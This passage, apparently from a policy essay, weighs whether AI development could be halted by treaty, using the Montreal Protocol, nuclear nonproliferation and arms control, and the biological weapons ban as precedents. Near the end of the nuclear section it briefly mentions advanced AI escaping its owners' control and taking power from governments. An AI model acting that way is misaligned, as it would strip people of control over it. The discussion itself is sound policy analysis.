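Relatively few companies made CFCs. DuPont, an American firm, was the largest producer, and Imperial Chemical Industries dominated in Britain. Governments could therefore control the gases at the factory without policing every owner of a refrigerator. Substitutes also arrived faster than industry had predicted. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) writes that countries were able to exceed their initial targets within years because new products and processes quickly became available.

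The protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying goods from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. On Alexander's lake, farms outside the pact earn far more than its members. A trade ban reduces that advantage because outsiders lose suppliers and customers, and lose more with each country that joins. Barrett has called for a similar "stick" in climate policy, as Inside Climate News reports in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

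Punishment alone would have been a weak reason to join for countries that had caused little of the damage and still had most of their refrigerators to buy. China and India stayed out at first, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer parties meet their obligations. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects. Countries still bargain hard over the fund. It had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press in *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that $335 million of this is unspent money carried over.

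The parties also made the treaty easy to tighten. A qualified majority can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Only new chemicals require a formal amendment. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the atmosphere and the available substitutes. Negotiators in 1987 could thus accept a cut too small to solve the problem, knowing they could revise it as the evidence improved.

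### Why DuPont changed its position

In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative". The company and its allies ran a public relations campaign against the theory and lobbied against the toughest American controls. In 1986, however, DuPont supported an international freeze on emissions, although it still denied any imminent hazard. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, days after an expert panel set up by NASA had confirmed that the chemicals were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

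Sunstein considers the reasons unclear. The company had a reputation to protect, and CFCs were not especially profitable. It may also have expected to beat foreign firms in the market for substitutes, and European Community officials suspected that American producers had already developed some in secret. Grundmann emphasises that American manufacturers wanted to compete on equal terms with European firms, which faced no regulation like the American Clean Air Act. The timing of the 1988 announcement suggests that the science also influenced the decision.

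These motives are compatible, and most of them depended on other producers also having to stop. DuPont warned that an agreement needed to include as many countries as possible, because otherwise production would move to those that hadn't signed. Fatalists have the same worry about unilateral restraint, but DuPont took it as a reason to support a binding agreement.

The substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont shelved much of its research on them around 1980, when further controls looked unlikely, and resumed it when controls looked likely. The search for substitutes was probably the closest thing to a race in this history, and it helped the treaty.

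### Whether there was a race

CFC companies competed for sales, and some governments protected their own producers. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports and led the opposition to controls. But no government believed that a rival would gain power over it by making more CFCs, and a producer had no reason to increase its output just because another was about to.

Sunstein, drawing on Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, concludes that the protocol's requirements would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had complied. The EPA estimated, in 1985 dollars, that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. These figures can fill in a payoff table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, if one assumes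 that the benefits of American and foreign cuts add up.

| Net benefit to the United States (trillions of 1985 dollars) | Others cut CFCs | Others do not |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts CFCs | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| United States does not | 2.2 | 0 |

Cutting gives the higher payoff in both columns, whereas racing does in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the benefits come from preventing skin cancer deaths as late as 2165, so they depend heavily on how one values lives in the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated them fiftyfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs.

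Several critics doubt that such calculations explain American policy. Grundmann argues that a coalition of scientists and officials prevailed despite long resistance from the Reagan White House, and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. Sunstein relies on a participant in the talks who called a study by the president's economic advisers a major break in the internal dispute. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects more generally that national totals are a poor guide to what governments do. These objections concern why the United States acted when it did, but they don't change the payoffs. Whatever leads its government to act, a country that has little to lose by stopping alone is not in the fatalist's trap.

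Other countries, with growing demand for refrigerators and little money, could hope to use cheap CFCs while others repaired the ozone layer. Their incentives were much closer to those of the fish farmers, which is why the trade rules and the fund mattered even though the United States needed neither. The United States also had an interest in getting other countries to join. On the EPA's figures, about 60 per cent of the American benefit depended on foreign cuts, and production that moved abroad would have reduced the rest.

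The ozone case shows that states can overcome a free-rider problem, but not that they can stop a race for a quick and overwhelming advantage, so it does not refute the fatalist's conditional claim. Barnett and colleagues could treat CFCs as they treat nuclear power, as a technology that people could give up because something else served the same purpose.

### How much the protocol changed

Estimates of the protocol's effect usually compare the real atmosphere with a simulated one in which nobody controls CFCs. In a simulation published in 2009 by a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman, production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites an estimate that the protocol's original measures will also avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

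Such a simulation measures the effect of controlling CFCs at all, which is larger than the difference the treaty itself made. Without a protocol, the United States would still have had its aerosol ban and strong reasons to go further. Sunstein notes that many countries cut their emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. Crediting the treaty with those early cuts would be a clear example of treaty selection bias.

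The case that the Montreal Protocol had a large effect is stronger for what came after the first American reductions. Poorer countries joined after the parties had offered them money, and the trade rules made it risky for a company to build a CFC plant in a country outside the protocol. The revisions of 1990 and 1992 also went far beyond what most governments would accept in 1987. The protocol probably deserves little credit for the first American reductions but a good deal for making the phase-out global. Nobody can measure its effect precisely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if rich countries had acted and the treaty had failed.

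### The CFC-11 breach

The most serious known violation concerned CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries were supposed to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should shrink over time, so the rise pointed to new production.

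In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Two stations, one in South Korea and one in Japan, sample air blowing off the Asian mainland, and the researchers combined the peaks in CFC-11 measured there with models of the winds to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11.

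The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and enforcement. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

Verification succeeded in that outsiders detected the cheating without access to the factories. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, in which inspectors may see too much, did not arise, because an air sample reveals no military secrets. But about six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication, and scientists could not locate all of the source because large parts of the world are out of range of any suitable station. The delay was tolerable because ozone depletion builds up slowly and an illegal foam factory gives nobody power over its neighbours. Taking six years to detect that a country was building a decisive weapon could be fatal to an agreement.

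### How complete the halt is

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

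The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000, or about 10 to 20 per cent above its actual peak of 10.5 million. The difference is modest because the comparison is with 2000, when the controls had already been working for a decade, rather than with a world without controls.

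The protocol also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because the negotiators expected very little to escape and thought that this use would decline. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The researchers estimate that about 3.6 per cent of the material now escapes, rather than the 0.5 per cent the negotiators assumed, and that this could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, even if every country complies with the protocol.

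Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis of the discrepancy and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. WMO warns that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News in *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). After nearly four decades, the halt is close to complete for the substances it covers, but it still depends on monitoring instruments that need funding.

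### Which conditions AI shares

An important similarity between frontier AI and CFCs is that a small number of companies make an essential input. Aguirre's proposal to build an agreement on compute relies on this. Governments could in principle deny advanced chips to countries that stay out of the agreement, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol denied CFCs to countries that stayed out of theirs. An AI treaty would also benefit from schedules that its parties can tighten without renegotiating the whole treaty, because knowledge of the danger is bound to change.

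A halt to AI development would be harder to verify. Escaped CFCs mix into an atmosphere that every country can sample, while a training run leaves no comparable trace there. The incentives may differ even more. The United States could protect many of its citizens from skin cancer by cutting its own emissions. A country that stopped developing AI would remove only its own contribution to the danger, and it might consider itself worse off if it expected a rival to continue and gain a decisive advantage.

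The availability of substitutes is the most doubtful point in the comparison with AI. The history of DuPont's research suggests that the expectation of a ban can lead to a substitute, so the lack of one today does not rule it out. Narrower AI systems might do much of the work that buyers want from more general ones. But a government that wants AI in order to dominate its rivals will not accept a substitute that lacks this power, a problem that did not arise with CFCs because they gave no one such power.

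## Limits on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons, unlike CFCs, give a country power over its rivals, so they are a better test of whether rivals can hold back from something dangerous and valuable. Governments have tried to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons through nonproliferation agreements, and to restrain the states that have them through arms control agreements. Nonproliferation has gone much better than arms control, but people who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI often don't distinguish between the two.

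The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620. France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had 1,105 between them.

### Forecasts that failed

In 1960 Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country physically able to make an atomic bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project, was arguably already a counterexample, but most experts shared Healey's pessimism. *Predicting Proliferation*, Moeed Yusuf's survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, found that an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview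 Philanthropy, cites the survey in his account of this history in the magazine Asterisk.

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study naming eight states that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and South Africa built its bombs later, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The study did not name Pakistan or North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons today.

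The forecasts also changed in response to recent events. The CIA had expected only one more country to acquire nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's test it listed ten countries that might do so.

The forecasts were wrong partly because many forecasters assumed the main barriers to building a bomb were technical, so they expected more bombs as more countries built reactors. But the forecasts also alarmed the governments that could limit the spread. Kennedy's warning might have come true if nobody had acted on it, so the forecasting error does not show that the spread would have stopped by itself.

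### The bargain in the Nonproliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear states, and from 1965 they negotiated seriously on a treaty to prevent them. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being. They could not help others get the bomb, and they had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though without a deadline. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear technology.

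The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while the uranium in power reactors typically contains less than 5 per cent and the uranium in weapons about 90 per cent. Few plants can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so inspectors concentrate on those. They aim to detect a diversion of material before the state can turn it into a weapon.

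*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, uses a model to explain why an offer of technology might succeed where an offer of money would fail. A leader could offer to pay a rival to stay out of a race, but it would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to be caught, and a rival that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the rival stays close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops. In the model, when the prize for winning is large, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

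Civilian nuclear help can bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all of which had active weapons programmes, also stayed out for years. India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted the main exporters of nuclear technology to agree on which goods they would sell only under safeguards, and to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty had 91 members by 1975 and has since grown to 191. Its members made it permanent in 1995.

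### Why most states abstained

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and about 40 are able to build them, according to an estimate that Stafford and Trager cite. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while remaining a member. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left before its first test. Selection bias could produce this record even if the treaty had no effect, since a government that wants the bomb has good reason not to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this bias statistically and still found that the treaty reduced proliferation.

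The historian Francis Gavin gives more weight to American power. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, to allies as well as enemies, has been a central aim of American strategy since 1945. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb and threatened to withdraw help from those that tried to get it. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons work under American pressure. The Soviet Union kept its own allies in the Warsaw Pact from building weapons.

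The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from ever starting a nuclear programme, so there is nothing to punish. Countries that start one anyway tend to have little to lose, and sanctions then fail against them. Counting only imposed sanctions, such as those that failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building the bomb, would therefore understate how well the threat works.

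Cost only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a bomb. Germany, Japan and Sweden could easily have afforded nuclear weapons but did not build them.

Many governments may have had little use for nuclear weapons. Robichaud argues that most states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against nuclear weapons, and that a norm against acquiring them may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. But a German bomb would have brought few benefits partly because of American protection, so lack of interest was partly tied to American policy. The treaty also let neighbours reassure one another. In Latin America, all 33 countries eventually joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

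Most of the states that chose not to build nuclear weapons were not racing anyone, so their restraint is weaker evidence that a race can be halted. Argentina and Brazil came closer to a race, as regional rivals with enrichment programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. However, neither had a bomb, and relations had already improved when their military governments fell in the 1980s. South Korea faced a hostile neighbour, but a powerful ally did much to enforce its restraint, so its case differs from an agreement among equals.

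### South Africa, Iraq, North Korea and Iran

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. It had six, and no other African state had any. President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them after he took office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the former arsenal in 1993, and the IAEA then checked its records and facilities. So a state can give up a weapon that none of its neighbours has. But South Africa had less reason to want the bomb as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and its government wanted to escape international isolation. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

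Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but secretly worked on nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha while scientists carried out the secret work, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA had to rely mainly on what Iraq declared. The programme was exposed only as a result of the 1991 Gulf War, and UN teams then destroyed it. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access but binds only the states that accept it, about 140 so far.

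In the early 1990s the IAEA found that North Korea, another member of the treaty, had secretly separated plutonium. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew for years what it was doing, so detection was not the main problem. They did not think that stopping it by force was worth a war. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads in 2026, and its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that the country has enough material for at least 30 more.

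Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limit. Before June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times the amount at which the IAEA considers it can no longer rule out a bomb (roughly 25 kilograms, in highly enriched form). Most of the work of enrichment is done at lower concentrations, so going from 60 to 90 per cent takes relatively little.

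Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to its November 2026 report, printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void two months later. Another war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

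In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran can verify where the enriched uranium is, though that doesn't mean Iran is building a bomb. The agency has also not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan since Iran declared it in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

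SIPRI argues that the 2025 strikes on Iran undermined their own goal because they ended continuous monitoring. They may also discourage openness elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states already resist inspections that could help an attacker. Governments have now seen enemies bomb sites that were under inspection. Robichaud, writing before the strikes, thought Iran might already have succeeded if it had been patient, since the treaty allows a country to come very close to a weapon without breaking it.

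Nonproliferation has limited the number of nuclear states for more than half a century, with few failures. It has not completely halted the spread of nuclear weapons, and nobody can currently say whether it still holds in Iran.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

When the United States first proposed to put atomic energy under international control, no other country had a bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect everything else. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

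The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all bombs first and controls afterward. The Americans would then have given up their bombs before they could check whether anyone else was building one. The American order would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly. Under either order, the United States would have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was gone. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

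In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from this period that radical plans for control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, although the support may be fragile or cynical. They also think secrecy probably did harm. Their account doesn't support the view that such a proposal is unthinkable, or that a good one would have been enough.

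According to Robichaud, the effort failed partly because neither President Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Because each leader could imagine being safer with the bomb, their situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt.

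The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In a report from the same year, American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. The United States could hardly have relied on its spies to verify a ban when their estimate was off by almost four years.

### Treaties between the superpowers

Later agreements were less ambitious. Each restricted some part of the competition and left other parts open.

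| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Underground tests |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, and defences against missiles | The number of warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
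| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads on each side, under the treaty's counting rules | Short-range and stored warheads |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side | Short-range and stored warheads |

The 1963 treaty didn't ban underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris that other countries can detect, much as they can detect escaped CFCs. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept only about three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both countries kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. In 1996 governments concluded a comprehensive test ban. It has never entered into force, but most nuclear states stopped testing around that time. By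 May 2026, diplomats were discussing the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume testing.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) show how a limit can redirect a race. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count without inspectors, but the United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile. SALT II was never ratified, though both sides broadly observed its limits for some years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections inside his country, and the parties destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

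The world's arsenal peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, and is now about 83 per cent smaller. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and its successors explain only part of the decline. The American stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to about 22,000 by late 1989, although no treaty limited its total size. The Soviet stockpile grew for fourteen years after SALT I. The steepest cuts came after 1989, as the Cold War ended. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty.

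This pattern suggests that the end of the rivalry did more to reduce the arsenals than the treaties did to end the rivalry. Still, the treaties made the reductions easier to trust and harder to reverse. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that the treaty's limits slowed Russian deployments, and that its whole value was in making the two sides predictable to each other. The treaty slowed and capped deployments, but neither country ever stopped being a nuclear power or stopped designing new weapons.

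### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, as Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) explains. Its verification had failed earlier. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and ended the required data exchange. Both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits, and WHEE notes that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them.

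In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty covered neither Russia's short-range weapons nor China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that an agreement with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China refuses to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia says any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

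Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

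The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that stocks of usable warheads rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026. SIPRI expects both Russia and the United States to deploy more in the coming years. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current usable stock of either Russia or the United States.

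Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on naming Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman describes a deadlock over a single regional issue in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), but the conference's president said there were difficulties with more than one section.

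Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already weakened the text to try to reach agreement, dropping a call for talks on a successor to New START and every reference to North Korea's programme. The failure doesn't change any state's legal obligations, and no member left the treaty over it. But states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them partly in return for progress on disarmament, and the largest arsenals no longer have any binding limit.

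### Stopping the first builder

Fatalists, including the founders of Mechanize, point out that the leading rivals built nuclear weapons and kept them. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council did so. The fatalists' critics reply that most states able to build nuclear weapons never did. Both points are true, but only the fatalists' point is relevant to whether an agreement can stop the first builder of a new technology.

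The United States began its bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the United States continued its work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning this, and few if any of his colleagues did the same. Earlier that year, another physicist, Niels Bohr, had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was ready, but they refused. Governments never negotiated an agreement to prevent the first bomb, so we can't know whether one would have worked. The project is a discouraging precedent for halting an AI race, though it is only one case and it took place during a world war.

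Stafford and Trager explain why a first weapon is harder to give up than a larger stockpile. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, being able to destroy it twice adds little. An unfinished bomb is worth almost nothing, so nearly all the gain comes from the last step. When each superpower already had thousands of warheads, hiding a few hundred more would not have given either a decisive advantage, which is partly why they could accept limits on their arsenals. Stafford and Trager think a race for transformative AI would look more like the race to the first bomb.

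Nuclear nonproliferation is a better precedent for limiting who has a dangerous kind of AI after someone has built it than for preventing anyone from building it. Nonproliferation relied on states that already had nuclear weapons to protect and threaten the others. Governments trying to stop everyone from building such an AI could not rely on a state that already had it. And if the first system caused a catastrophe, limiting the number of later ones would come too late.

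Early nuclear history may be too pessimistic a guide in one respect. The bomb did not threaten to escape its owner's control and act against him, so the United States had little reason to fear succeeding in building it. Governments that shared Aguirre's view that advanced AI would take power from them rather than give it to them would have a reason to hold back that Truman and Stalin lacked. But they would have to believe this before it happened, whereas the norm against nuclear weapons grew out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

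AI resembles nuclear weapons in only some of the ways that make controls practical. Robichaud compares computing power with enriched uranium and plutonium, and engineers have proposed checking chips much as the IAEA checks uranium. But inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade material by measuring it, whereas the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Experts also agree on what a nuclear accident is and which activities lead to a bomb, but they have no such agreement about AI. The nuclear rules took about three decades and several shocks to become strong. Robichaud takes this as a reason not to despair if the first AI rules are weak, but it is reassuring only if there is as much time to strengthen them.

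## The ban on biological weapons

Unlike the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies the same ban to every member, including those that already had the weapons. Its terms make it the closest precedent for a complete halt. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, violated it on an enormous scale for about twenty years.

### From the Geneva Protocol to the Cold War

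The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It didn't ban making or storing them, and many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union joined in 1928. That year a Soviet military council secretly ordered a biological weapons programme, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first. Other Soviet leaders considered his statement a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had biological weapons.

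Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it. During the Second World War it used biological weapons in China and killed prisoners in experiments. Britain, Canada and the United States started their own programmes, largely because they feared a German one, although Germany turned out to have done little offensive work. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes how both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The American programme had a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas.

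### Why Nixon renounced the weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review by the National Security Council had found that they gave the country no compelling military advantage. They were slow and unreliable, and the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Nixon overruled them.

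American planners also worried that states that couldn't afford nuclear weapons might turn to biological weapons, which were relatively cheap. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading message to such states that biological weapons had little military use. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. Nixon also faced criticism at home and abroad for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam, which probably made a gesture of restraint more attractive.

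Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought that the United States would be no worse off without them whatever the Soviets did. If they were right, the country was not in the fatalist's trap, just as it was not with CFCs. However, a Senate committee learned in 1975 that CIA staff had kept small quantities of banned toxins against Nixon's orders.

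### The convention

Diplomats had always discussed biological and chemical weapons together until Britain, which had already abandoned its own offensive programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but agreed in 1971. Soviet and American negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It now has 189 members.

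Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. They may keep biological agents for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. The same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how its staff intend to use their work.

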